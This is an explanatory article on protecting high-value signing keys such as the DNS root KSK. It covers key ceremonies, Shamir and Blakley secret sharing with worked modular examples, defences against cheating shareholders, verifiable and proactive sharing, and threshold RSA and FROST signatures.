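# Threshold secret sharing and key ceremonies for high-value signing keys

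## Signing roots and why their keys are divided

A signing root is a private cryptographic key whose signatures other keys, devices or systems accept without further proof. One such key is at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as www.example.org into network addresses. Others authenticate software updates or the certificates of secure websites. Anyone who controls a signing root can make false data pass as genuine wherever its signatures are accepted, and an operator who loses it may be unable to replace it quickly. Organizations therefore divide control of these keys among several people. Some use secret sharing, which splits a secret mathematically so that a set number of pieces recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. Many also access the key only during a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded session.

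### Signatures and the chain of trust

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, a private one that the owner keeps secret and a public one that the owner publishes. To sign a document, the owner's software runs it through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short digest, and then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can hash the document again and use the key to check the signature against the new digest. If a single character of the document has changed, the check fails. Deriving the private key from the public key is not feasible in practice, so security depends on keeping the private key secret. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes signers responsible for guarding their private keys and warns that following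 the standard does not by itself make a system secure.

A valid signature shows only that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this data. It does not show who signed it, whether they had permission, or whether the data is correct. Custody rules exist to provide those assurances.

The check also depends on the verifier having the right public key. An attacker who substitutes their own public key can produce signatures that verify. A key the verifier already trusts can sign the new public key, but the verifier then needs a reason to trust the signing key too. The chain must therefore end at a trust anchor, which is a public key, or the hash of one, that the verifier holds in advance. In the DNS, the verifier is a resolver, the program that looks up names for a user. Arends, Austein and colleagues (2005), in *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements*, the standard that introduces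 signed DNS data, expect a resolver to get its first trust anchor by a secure route outside the DNS. In practice, the anchor usually comes in a software vendor's installation package or update.

The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let a resolver check that an answer came from the zone (an administrative portion of the DNS) responsible for the name and that nobody altered it on the way. DNSSEC can also prove that a name does not exist, but it does not keep queries confidential or protect against denial-of-service attacks. The root has two key pairs. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs the root's data, and the key signing key (KSK) signs only the root's set of public keys. Because that set includes the ZSK's public half, a resolver that trusts the KSK can accept the ZSK too. The KSK can therefore stay locked away most of the time. According to *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the schedule kept by IANA,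 which administers the DNS root, the operator usually holds four ceremonies a year and in a typical one uses the KSK to sign the ZSKs for a three-month period.

Suppose a resolver looks up www.example, in a top-level zone called "example".

1. The resolver already holds the root KSK, or its hash, as its trust anchor. It fetches the root's set of public keys and confirms that this KSK signed the set.
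2. The set contains the ZSK. The resolver uses it to check the root's signature on a short record that holds the hash of a key belonging to "example".
3. It fetches the keys of "example", finds the one that matches the hash, and confirms that this key signed the zone's own key set.
4. With a key from that set, it checks the signature on the address of www.example.

A longer domain name adds more links of the same kind. Each key in the chain is trusted because of the key above it, except the KSK at the top, which *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes as the single trust anchor for the whole system.

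The DNS root's current key-signing key is KSK-2024. It replaced KSK-2017 on 11 October 2026, only the second such replacement since the root was first signed in 2010. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the DNS, said the switch went to plan, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026), though ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems.

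### Misuse and loss

Someone who stole the KSK could sign a false set of root keys that included a ZSK of their own. They could use that ZSK to vouch for a false key for "example", and so on down to a false address for any name they chose. They would still need a way to deliver these answers to the victim's resolver, for instance by controlling the network in between, but the resolver would find every link of the chain valid. An insider with access to the key could do much the same in one unauthorized signing session, without stealing it. Theft is also hard to notice, because copying a key leaves the original in place. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) calls undetected theft, tampering or unauthorized use "completely unacceptable".

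For most keys, loss is less serious than compromise. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft of its general guidance, weighs the continuity of operations that recovering a lost key allows against the risk of exposing the key, and notes that replacing the key may be better. Replacement is fairly easy in the DNS below the root. If the operator of "example" loses its key, it generates another and requests publication of the new hash in the root zone.

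The root zone has no parent zone that could authenticate a new key, so resolvers around the world store its trust anchor themselves, and the operator cannot change those copies directly. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes how resolvers can update automatically. A resolver trusts a new key after observing it in the root, signed by the current key, for a period that ICANN gives as 30 days. If the current key is lost, the operator can no longer use it to introduce a successor. KSK-2024 first appeared in the root in January 2025 and began signing 21 months later. An emergency could leave far less time. By the published schedule, the ceremony of 12 November 2026 covered the ZSKs for January to March 2027, and the next one, on 10 February, covers April to June. If the KSK were lost just before the February ceremony, the prepared signatures would run out about seven weeks later. Lookups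 would then fail on resolvers that hold a trust anchor for the root, because they expect signed answers from it and would not fall back to unsigned ones.

A successor that resolvers already trust would reduce the harm, which is one reason IANA plans to publish each new KSK about two years before it is due to start signing. KSK-2024 has no such successor yet. IANA has scheduled the next key to be generated on 30 April 2027.

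So the operator has to prevent both misuse and loss, and the obvious measures against either one make the other worse. Some invented numbers show how. Say that any one storage place has a 1 percent chance per year of a successful theft and a 1 percent chance of destruction, and that these events are independent. With one copy of the key in one place, each danger stands at 1 percent. With five copies in five places, the chance of losing all of them falls to one in ten billion, but a thief needs only one copy, and the chance that at least one gets stolen rises to about 4.9 percent. Going back from five copies to one undoes the damage on theft and brings back the 1 percent risk of total loss. (Real accidents and burglaries are not independent, which makes the gain from copying smaller than the arithmetic suggests.)

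In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) judged a single, well-guarded location to be the most secure place to keep a key but also "highly unreliable", since one computer breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage could make the key inaccessible. Extra copies increase the risk of break-ins, betrayal and human error. Encrypting the key doesn't help much, because the decryption key then needs protection too. Shamir therefore proposed storing no complete copies at all.

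### Two people, two components, any three of seven

Three arrangements for involving more than one person often get mixed up, partly because all of them put several people in a room.

Under two-person control, two employees may both know the combination to a safe that holds a signing key, but neither may ever be alone with the safe open. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control*, taken from US national-security instructions, requires continuous surveillance by at least two authorized people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure and each familiar with the security requirements. A second person who cannot follow what the first is doing therefore does not meet the definition. Because the key itself is not divided, either employee could break the rule by opening the safe alone and taking it.

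Split knowledge divides the information instead. In the textbook example, one person knows the first three digits of a six-digit safe combination and another knows the last three. Neither can open the safe alone right away, but each has only a thousand combinations left to try, rather than a million. NIST's glossary gives two definitions of *split knowledge*. The looser one requires only that no one person know the whole, which these halves would satisfy. They would not meet the stricter one, under which each component on its own conveys no knowledge of the original key.

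Meeting the stricter definition takes little extra work. Suppose the combination is 482915. The first person receives six random digits, say 730164. The second receives 752851, chosen so that adding the two numbers digit by digit, ignoring carries, gives the combination. Either number alone is consistent with all million possible combinations. Recovering the combination requires both numbers, so it is lost if either person forgets theirs or dies. This form of split knowledge therefore reduces misuse but makes loss more likely than with one keeper.

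An m-of-n threshold removes that weakness by requiring any m of n people. If any three of seven card holders can open a device, two dishonest holders cannot open it by themselves, and the device can still be opened if four holders fall ill or lose their cards. There are 35 possible groups of three. Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive carries a copy of the signature key, signing is convenient, but any one of them can easily commit fraud. If all of them must sign every cheque together, one absence stops payments. With a threshold of three, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

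The term "split knowledge" does not always mean the same thing. The glossary entry also quotes NIST's own key-management guidance, which uses it for schemes in which any k of n shares suffice, which others would call threshold schemes. When a document prescribes "split knowledge", it is worth checking whether everyone who holds a share must be present.

### The key, its activation and the decision

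A threshold only sets how many of something are required, which can be pieces of a key, cards that switch on a device, or votes on what the device should sign. These are separate matters in the DNS root, and the later sections discuss them separately too.

The KSK stays whole inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys without revealing them. The operator instead divides the wrapping key that encrypts the KSK's backups. Under IANA's policy, seven outside volunteers called Recovery Key Share Holders each keep one share of the wrapping key, and any five shares recover it. Five holders still couldn't sign anything with their shares alone, because the wrapping key only decrypts a backup, and the backups are kept in sealed bags in safes at the operator's own facilities.

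Other volunteers, the Crypto Officers, activate the KSK. Each facility has seven, and three of them must present their credentials before the HSM will use the key. The credentials contain no part of the KSK, so if all seven were lost, the key would still be complete inside the HSM, but nobody could use it. The protection they provide depends on physical custody, because the policy, a public document, sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. The policy also requires that the officers come from organizations unconnected with ICANN, with its affiliate that operates the KSK, or with Verisign, which operates the ZSK.

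The policy allows the KSK to sign only the root's set of public keys, or itself as proof that the operator possesses it. The new ZSKs come from Verisign, and the KSK operator must authenticate them, either by a proof that leads back to the previous set or through recognized representatives who attest to them by another channel. A standing committee must approve any departure from these rules. DNSSEC itself enforces none of them, so they depend on people and procedures. As Arends and colleagues point out, the difference between a KSK and a ZSK is purely operational and validation ignores it, so a resolver would accept other root data signed directly by the KSK.

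In Shamir's cheque-signing company, an executive who puts a magnetic card into the machine supplies a share of the key, helps to activate the machine and, presumably, approves the cheque, all at once. That is probably why people so easily assume that a threshold on one of these is a threshold on all three. At the DNS root, however, three honest Crypto Officers with genuine credentials could activate an intact KSK and have it sign a false set of keys if nobody present could tell the false set from the right one.

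## Shamir's secret sharing, step by step

### Splits that need every component

The two-person split of the combination 482915 also works for larger groups and for cryptographic keys. Software usually does it with XOR ("exclusive or"), an operation on bits that gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. XORing with the same string twice restores the original. The dealer, the person or program that splits the secret, generates a separate random string as long as the key for each person except the last, who gets the XOR of the key with all those random strings.

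To split the four-bit key 1011 among three people, the dealer draws 0110 and 1100 at random and XORs both with the key to get the third component, 0001. XORing all three components gives 1011 again. Any two people hold only random bits, so all 16 keys remain possible to them. The same method can also hedge against a broken cipher. In *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Feldman (1987) splits a secret into two XOR components and encrypts each with a different scheme, so that an attacker has to break both.

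As with the safe combination, losing one component loses the key, but XOR can support a threshold if each person holds several components. To let any three of five people recover the key, the dealer splits it into ten components, one for each pair of people, and gives each component to the three people outside that pair. Every pair then lacks one component, and any three people have all ten between them. Each person has to look after six components.

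The number of locks and keys grows quickly with the size of the group. Shamir's 1979 paper opens with a similar textbook puzzle, in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. In Shamir's scheme, each scientist would carry a single number no larger than the secret.

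### Any three of five

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². In general, any m points with different x-values lie on exactly one polynomial of degree m − 1 or less. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the value of such a polynomial at x = 0, and the shares are other points on it.

1. The dealer picks a prime number p larger than both the secret and the number of holders. All arithmetic from here on is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
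2. The dealer draws m − 1 random coefficients, each from 0 to p − 1, and puts the secret s in front of them as the constant term: f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹.
3. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Holders also need to remember their own number.
4. The dealer erases the secret and the polynomial.

Suppose the secret is 11, the prime is 17, and any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret. The dealer draws the coefficients 3 and 7, so f(x) = 11 + 3x + 7x².

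| Holder | f(x) before reduction | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 11 |
| 3 | 83 | 15 |
| 4 | 135 | 16 |
| 5 | 201 | 14 |

Holder 2's share happens to equal the secret. This does holder 2 no good, since nothing about the number 11 gives that away.

To recover the secret, three holders could solve for all the coefficients, but they only need the value at zero. Lagrange's interpolation formula gives it directly as a weighted sum of the shares. If the holders have numbers x₁ to xₘ and shares y₁ to yₘ, then

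s = λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … + λₘyₘ (mod p),

where the weight λⱼ is the product of the fractions xᵢ / (xᵢ − xⱼ) over all the other holders i in the group.

For holders 1, 2 and 3, the first weight is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. The other two are −3 and 1. The secret is therefore 3·4 − 3·11 + 15 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17.

Other groups of holders use different weights. For holders 1, 3 and 5, the weights are 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8, which become whole numbers modulo p. Dividing by 8 means multiplying by 15, because 8·15 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The weights become 4, 3 and 11, and 4·4 + 3·15 + 11·14 = 215, which again leaves a remainder of 11. The modulus p has to be prime so that every number except zero has an inverse to multiply by.

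The weights depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can compute them without seeing any shares. This is convenient when every holder is honest, but a dishonest holder can exploit it.

The prime 17 is too small for real use, since anyone could try all 17 possible secrets. For a real key, the dealer either uses a very large prime or cuts the key into blocks and shares each block separately. Shamir calculated that 16-bit blocks are enough for up to about 64,000 shares.

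The scheme also allows for changes of staff. A sixth holder would get f(6) = 9, and the five existing shares would not change. But somebody has to compute that value, and anyone who has the whole polynomial also has the secret. Removing a holder is harder, because it works only if the departing person makes the share inaccessible, "even to himself", as Shamir put it. He also suggested giving senior people more than one share. With a threshold of three, a company president with three shares could act alone, while a vice-president with two would need one other executive.

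### What two holders can learn

Suppose holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, 4 and 11, to try to work out the secret. They know the threshold, the prime and the method. For any candidate secret, they can find a polynomial that fits it and both shares.

| Candidate secret | Polynomial that fits | Share 3 would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11x + 10x² | 4 |
| 1 | 1 + x + 2x² | 5 |
| 2 | 2 + 8x + 11x² | 6 |
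| 11 | 11 + 3x + 7x² | 15 |
| 14 | 14 + 7x | 1 |
| 16 | 16 + 4x + x² | 3 |

The other eleven candidates work the same way. The recovery formula gives the secret as share 3 minus 4, so each possible value of the missing share gives a different secret. The two holders have no information about the missing share.

Every candidate secret fits the two shares, and because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, the shares give no reason to favor one candidate over another. The dealer drew one of 17 × 17 = 289 equally likely pairs of coefficients. For each possible secret, exactly one of those pairs gives holders 1 and 2 the shares 4 and 11, so the chance of seeing these shares was 1 in 289 whatever the secret was.

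The general argument works the same way, and LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, makes it by counting polynomials. For any given secret, the dealer could have drawn pᵐ⁻¹ polynomials. If a group has u holders, where u is smaller than m, then pᵐ⁻¹⁻ᵘ of those polynomials also pass through any particular set of u points the group could hold. The probability of any particular set of u shares is the second number divided by the first, or 1/pᵘ. This probability doesn't depend on the secret, so to a group below the threshold, the shares look exactly like u random numbers.

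Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. It holds however much computing power an attacker has, because two shares contain no information about the secret. It also holds when some secrets are more likely than others from the start. If an attacker already suspected that the secret was either 11 or 12, with even odds, two shares would leave the odds even. However, perfect secrecy does not make a guessable secret hard to guess.

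An implementation mistake can easily break the guarantee. If the dealer in the example had used ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders, holders 1 and 2 would have received 21 and 45. From these two shares, they could work out that the secret is twice the last coefficient minus 3, and therefore odd. Because all the coefficients lie between 0 and 16, only six secrets would be possible: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13.

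A subtler mistake is to require a nonzero last coefficient so that the curve is a true parabola. In the table above, the secret 14 goes with a straight line, so holders 1 and 2 could then rule it out. This leak is negligible with a large prime. A predictable random number generator is a more serious problem, because an attacker who can predict both coefficients needs only one share to recover the secret. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends*, an essay on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's website, warns that all the coefficients must be random and that the scheme is otherwise only as good as the generator that produces them.

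### Blakley's planes

Shamir issued his paper as an MIT memo in May 1979. George Blakley, who had independently found a different solution, presented his paper at a conference that June.

Blakley's scheme uses geometry. For a threshold of three, the dealer picks a point in three-dimensional space whose first coordinate is the secret and whose other coordinates are random. Each holder receives a plane that passes through the point. Two planes meet in a line, which doesn't determine the first coordinate, and a third plane cuts the line at the point. For a threshold of m, the same construction works in m dimensions, and recovery means solving m linear equations in m unknowns. Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a set of university lecture slides, points out that the equations may not have a unique solution if the dealer chooses the planes carelessly, so the dealer has to check for this when creating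 the shares.

Blakley's shares are larger than Shamir's because a plane takes more numbers to describe than a point on a curve. Each of Blakley's shares consists of m numbers, while each of Shamir's consists of one. Shamir called Blakley's scheme "somewhat less efficient".

### False shares

The secrecy proof covers holders who try to learn the secret from too few shares, but not holders who submit false shares when the group meets to recover the secret.

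Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, and holder 1 announces 5 instead of 4. That share has a weight of 3, so the result increases by 3, and the group computes 3·5 − 3·11 + 15 = −3 ≡ 14 (mod 17). Holders 2 and 3 believe the secret is 14, while holder 1 subtracts 3 to get the real secret, 11. Tompa and Woll (1988) pointed out in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* that a single cheater can deceive everyone else in the group and be the only one to learn the secret.

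Tompa and Woll showed that cheating can still go undetected when most numbers are invalid as secrets, for instance when the scheme uses a huge prime and accepts only small values. This restriction would almost certainly expose a random error, but holder 1 knows the weights and can choose an error that shifts the result by exactly −1. (In the example, that means adding 11 to the share.) If the secret is valid, the value just below it almost always is too.

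How much this matters depends on what the secret is for and how the holders combine their shares. If the secret is a private signing key, the group can test the recovered value against the public key and see at once that it is wrong, but not who caused the error. By then holder 1 may already have the right key. If the holders enter their shares into a device that never displays the result, holder 1 can still spoil the recovery but learns nothing from it.

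Extra holders also help detect a false share. If four people attend, they can check whether all four shares lie on one polynomial of degree at most two. If all five attend and one share is false, they can identify it because the other four fit together. Three holders, the minimum, can't make either check because any three shares fit some polynomial of that degree.

In Tompa and Woll's remedy, the dealer evaluates the polynomial at random points instead of at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tells each holder only their own point. Cheaters then don't know the weights, so they can't control how a false share changes the recovered secret. A false polynomial with a different secret can agree with the true one in at most m − 1 places, so the cheaters succeed only if an honest holder's hidden point is one of those places. The dealer can make that as unlikely as they want by choosing a larger prime. For a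 128-bit secret and a threshold of three, a prime of about 159 bits keeps the cheaters' chance of success below one in a billion, even if they already know the secret.

This catches the cheaters but does not stop them from getting the secret first. Tompa and Woll's solution to that problem is elegant but laborious. They hide the real secret at a random position in a sequence of dummy values and share each value separately. The group recovers the values one at a time and stops at the first that isn't a dummy. To profit, the cheaters must submit false shares in the right round, and if they try too early, they almost certainly expose themselves. With 100 rounds, their chance of success is about 1 percent.

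### Shares that holders can check

Alternatively, the dealer can sign every share so that nobody can substitute a false one later. Feldman saw that this does not protect against a dishonest or faulty dealer, who could sign and hand out shares that do not lie on a single polynomial. Different groups of three would then recover different secrets, and nobody would find out until they needed the key.

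Verifiable secret sharing lets holders check their shares on receipt. In Feldman's version, the dealer publishes a disguised form of each coefficient that still allows some arithmetic but cannot feasibly be reversed. The disguised form is usually a fixed number raised to the power of the coefficient, modulo a second prime. Recovering the coefficient then means solving the discrete logarithm problem, and no efficient way to do this on ordinary computers is publicly known when the numbers are large and well chosen.

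In the running example, let the second prime be 103 and the fixed number 8. The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat after exactly 17 steps, so exponents behave like numbers modulo 17. The dealer's coefficients are 11, 3 and 7, and the dealer publishes

8¹¹ = 23, 8³ = 100 and 8⁷ = 72 (mod 103).

Multiplying powers adds their exponents. Holder 1's share should be 11 + 3 + 7, so 8 raised to that share should equal 23 × 100 × 72, which is 79 modulo 103. Holder 1 has the share 4, and 8⁴ is indeed 79. A false share of 5 would give 14, and anyone could see the mismatch. For holder i the test is

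8^(share) = 23 × 100^i × 72^(i²) (mod 103).

All the holders check their shares against the same three published numbers, so if every test succeeds, all the shares lie on the same polynomial. When they meet to recover the secret, they can repeat the test on each other's shares, which exposes the liar in Tompa and Woll's attack. The others can then call in another holder. If none is available, a cheater who has heard two honest shares still has an advantage. Feldman's scheme needs no replies from the holders, whereas earlier schemes required them to exchange messages with the dealer. He imagined using it to share a secret among an entire nation.

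Secrecy now depends on the discrete logarithm problem staying hard. The first published number is also computed from the secret without added randomness, so anyone who can guess the secret can confirm the guess. For signing keys this often reveals nothing new, because in several common signature schemes that number is the public key. Where it does matter, Pedersen's scheme, from *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, mixes extra randomness into the published values, so that groups below the threshold again learn nothing about the secret. Detecting a cheating dealer then depends on the discrete logarithm problem instead, because a dealer who could compute discrete logarithms could pass off inconsistent shares as good ones.

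### Refreshing the shares

Thieves have years to collect shares of a key that stays in service for years. They might burgle one holder's safe this year and another's three years later. Shamir's 1979 paper proposes switching to a new polynomial with the same constant term, so that shares stolen from the old polynomial can't be combined with shares of the new one.

In the example, we add the polynomial 5x + 2x², whose constant term is zero. Its values at x = 1 to 5 are 7, 1, 16, 1 and 7 modulo 17. Each holder adds the value at their own x to their share.

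| Holder | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

The new shares lie on 11 + 8x + 9x², and holders 1 to 3 recover 3·11 − 3·12 + 14 = 11 as before. A thief who combines the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with holder 3's new share gets 3·4 − 3·11 + 14 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, instead of 11. The thief cannot correct the error without knowing what holder 3 added.

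If one person chose the added polynomial, that would be another person to trust. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a method for all the holders, which in its setting are networked servers, to create the polynomial together. Each server draws its own random polynomial with a zero constant term and sends every other server the value meant for it. Each server then adds the values it has received to its share and erases the old share. The secret never appears anywhere during this process.

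A corrupted server could wreck the secret by using a constant term other than zero. Herzberg and colleagues therefore apply Feldman's test to each contribution, leaving out the factor for the constant term, so that only polynomials with a zero constant can pass. A server that receives a bad value publicly accuses the sender, which must then reveal the value and show that it matches the encrypted message it sent earlier. The other servers can then tell which of the two is at fault and leave that server's contribution out of the total. The scheme works as long as the attacker controls fewer servers than the threshold, and fewer than half of them, in any one period. With weekly refreshing, an attacker who would otherwise have had five years to break into enough servers has one week.

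The same idea can restore a lost share. If holder 4 loses a share and the others send theirs unchanged, holder 4 can compute the secret. To prevent this, the others first add a random polynomial whose value is zero at x = 4 instead of at x = 0. For example, adding 13 + 14x + x² changes the shares of holders 1 to 3 to 15, 5 and 11. Extending the curve through those three points to x = 4 gives 15 − 3·5 + 3·11 = 33, or 16 modulo 17, which is the lost share. At x = 0 the same points give 7, which reveals nothing about the secret, 11. As with refreshing, all the helpers contribute to the random polynomial, and none of them knows all of it.

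Refreshing suits a signing root because the holders can replace every share without changing the private key. The trust anchor stays the same, so no resolver or device needs a new public key. For the same reason, refreshing cannot repair a key that has already leaked. It also depends on the old shares being destroyed, because three old shares from the same period still recover the secret, however many times the holders have refreshed since. A server can erase its old share on schedule, although proving that no backup survives is difficult. If the shares are on cards in bank vaults, someone has to visit every vault, and a holder who secretly keeps an old card weakens the protection.

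Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later described attacks on the existing schemes that combine refreshing with verification, and proposed repairs. Unlike Shamir's basic scheme, refreshing and verification don't fit in a few lines of code or have a short proof.

### Where the secret still exists whole

Even with verification, Shamir's scheme relies on a dealer who has the complete secret before splitting it. Verification can show that the dealer distributed consistent shares, but not that the dealer kept no copy or that nobody was reading the computer's memory during the split. An organization that splits an existing key also has to account for every earlier copy of it.

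The holders can generate a new key without a dealer. Each holder draws a random number, splits it into shares and distributes them among the holders, and each then adds up the shares they hold. These totals are shares of the key, which is the sum of all the random numbers and which nobody has seen. Pedersen describes such a procedure. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a NIST bulletin by Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), lists it among the main attractions of threshold methods, because the key is then never in one place, even during setup.

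The other weak point is the machine that puts the shares back together. Shamir's cheque-signing device reads three cards, builds a temporary copy of the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. He argued that the device needed no protection against inspection because it contains no secret information, but that is true only between signatures. While the device is signing, it holds the entire key, and if somebody has tampered with it beforehand, it can keep or transmit the key. The thief can then sign without any cards. The three executives would have no way of noticing, because the cheque would look normal.

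Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) make the same distinction in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*. Splitting a key protects it while it is stored, but conventional signing software needs the whole key as input. They list several ways keys have leaked from working computers, including the Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read private memory, and the cold-boot attack, which recovers keys from memory chips seconds or even minutes after the chips are removed from the machine.

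The risk of reassembling the key on one machine depends on how often the shares are combined. The DNS root operator combines them only if it has to restore the KSK from an encrypted backup. The company in Shamir's example combines them to sign every cheque. An organization that signs that often must either trust the recombining machine completely or use a threshold signature, which the holders compute jointly without ever assembling the key.

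## Signing with m approvals without assembling the key

### Partial signatures in RSA

The idea is easiest to see in RSA, a signature system from the 1970s that is still widely used. An RSA public key consists of a modulus N, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The private key is another exponent, d. The signer turns the message into a number, raises it to the power d and keeps the remainder after division by N as the signature. The verifier raises the signature to the power e, again takes the remainder, and checks that it equals the original number.

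Take N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The signature on the message 2 is 2⁷ = 128, or 29 modulo 33, and it verifies because 29³ is 2 modulo 33. Now let one custodian hold the number 4 and another hold 3, which add up to 7. The first computes 2⁴ = 16 and the second computes 2³ = 8. Anyone can multiply these partial results to get 128, or 29 again, which is exactly the signature that the whole key would have produced. No machine needed the number 7 to sign. (With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 4 from the 16. With a real key, that would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem.)

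This is a 2-of-2 arrangement, so if either custodian loses their number, the other cannot sign. Shoup (2000) showed how to let any m of n holders sign in *Practical Threshold Signatures*.

If d is hidden in a polynomial, as in Shamir's scheme, the holders have to apply their weights in the exponent. Computing those weights requires division, which is not always possible there. Powers modulo 33 repeat every 10 steps, so the exponents behave like numbers modulo 10, and some numbers have no inverse modulo 10 because 10 is not prime. Suppose any two of three holders should be able to sign, and the dealer draws f(x) = 7 + 4x. The shares are 1, 5 and 9 modulo 10. Holders 1 and 3 would need the weights 3/2 and −1/2, but 2 has no inverse modulo 10. With a real key, the holders must not even know the number that takes the place of 10, because anyone who knows it can compute d from e.

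Shoup leaves out the division by 2, which doubles the weights to 3 and −1. Holder 1's partial result is 2¹ = 2, and holder 3's is 2⁹, or 17 modulo 33. Cubing the first and dividing by the second gives 16, which is the square of the signature. The cube of the signature is the message, 2, which is public. Dividing the cube by the square gives the signature, 2/16, which is 29 modulo 33.

For n holders, multiplying the weights by n! (1 × 2 × … × n) clears every possible denominator. The public exponent has to be a prime larger than n so that it shares no factor with the multiplier, which the last step requires.

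Each partial result in Shoup's scheme comes with a proof that the holder used the right share. Whoever combines the results can throw out false ones, so dishonest holders cannot block a signature as long as m honest holders respond. The holders do not need to exchange messages or be available at the same time, and the combined result is a standard RSA signature. The scheme needs a dealer to generate the primes. Damgård and Koprowski later removed this requirement in *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer*.

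### FROST in two rounds

FROST is a threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. It is specified in the Internet Research Task Force's informational RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues).

This example reuses the numbers from Feldman's test. The private key is 11, and the public key is 8¹¹ = 23 (mod 103). To make an ordinary Schnorr signature, the signer draws a nonce r, a random number used only once, and computes R = 8ʳ (mod 103). The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of R and z = r + 11c (mod 17), and the verifier checks that 8ᶻ = R × 23ᶜ (mod 103).

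This formula uses the private key only in addition and in multiplication by a public number, so a weighted sum of shares can replace the key. But the holders also have to create the nonce jointly, so they need to communicate. A coordinator, who has no secrets, passes messages between them.

1. In the first round, each participating holder draws two nonces and sends the coordinator a commitment to each, which is 8 raised to that nonce.
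2. In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Hashing these with the public key gives a binding factor for each holder. A holder's combined nonce is the first nonce plus the binding factor times the second.
3. Each holder computes R from the commitments, then the challenge c, and returns a signature share, which is the combined nonce plus c × weight × key share. The holder then deletes both nonces.
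4. The coordinator adds up the signature shares to get z.

Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 take part, with key shares 4, 11 and 15 and weights 3, −3 and 1. Holder 1 draws nonces 2 and 5 and has binding factor 2, so its combined nonce is 2 + 2·5 = 12. The combined nonces of holders 2 and 3 are 13 and 6. The challenge is 6.

| Holder | Combined nonce | c × weight × key share | Signature share (modulo 17) |
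|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 72 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 | −198 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 90 | 11 |

The signature shares add up to 29, which is 12 modulo 17, and R is 34. The verifier computes 8¹² and 34 × 23⁶ modulo 103 and gets 81 both times. The verifier cannot tell from the signature that three people made it.

The second nonce and the binding factor prevent an attack on earlier schemes. In those schemes, each holder used one nonce, and a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once, choose commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine the answers into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. The binding factor ties each answer to one message and one list of commitments.

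### What a dishonest participant can do

In the example, two dishonest holders cannot forge a signature or work out the key, but any one who takes part can stop a signature by sending a wrong number or none at all. FROST is weaker than Shoup's scheme in this respect, because everyone who starts a session has to finish it honestly. The coordinator can, however, find out who sent a wrong number. Modulo 103, the public version of holder 1's key share is 8⁴ = 79, and the combined commitment is 8¹² = 81. The signature share 16 passes because 8¹⁶ and 81 × 79¹⁸ are both 13. A false share of 15 would give 8¹⁵ = 66, which does not match. The coordinator can then start again with a different holder, and a separate protocol called ROAST does this automatically.

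The coordinator can also refuse to cooperate, or propose a harmful message. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate every message before signing it. FROST cannot validate messages for them. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, authorized signers approved a transaction that was not what it appeared to be.

Holders can accidentally reveal their key shares by using a nonce twice. If holder 1 answered the challenges 6 and 5 with the same combined nonce, the answers would be 16 and 4. The difference, 12, is the weight 3 times the key share, so the share is 4. In FROST, the binding factor changes with every message, so an attacker needs three such answers instead of two. A signing computer restored from a backup between the two rounds could repeat its nonces. Ordinary Ed25519 software avoids repeats by deriving the nonce from the key and the message. FROST forbids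 this, because other participants could change their own commitments to get a new challenge for the same nonce.

### Generating the key without a dealer

RFC 9591 does not specify how to generate the key, except in an appendix on using a dealer. The alternative to a dealer is Pedersen's distributed key generation, in which every holder acts as a dealer for part of the key.

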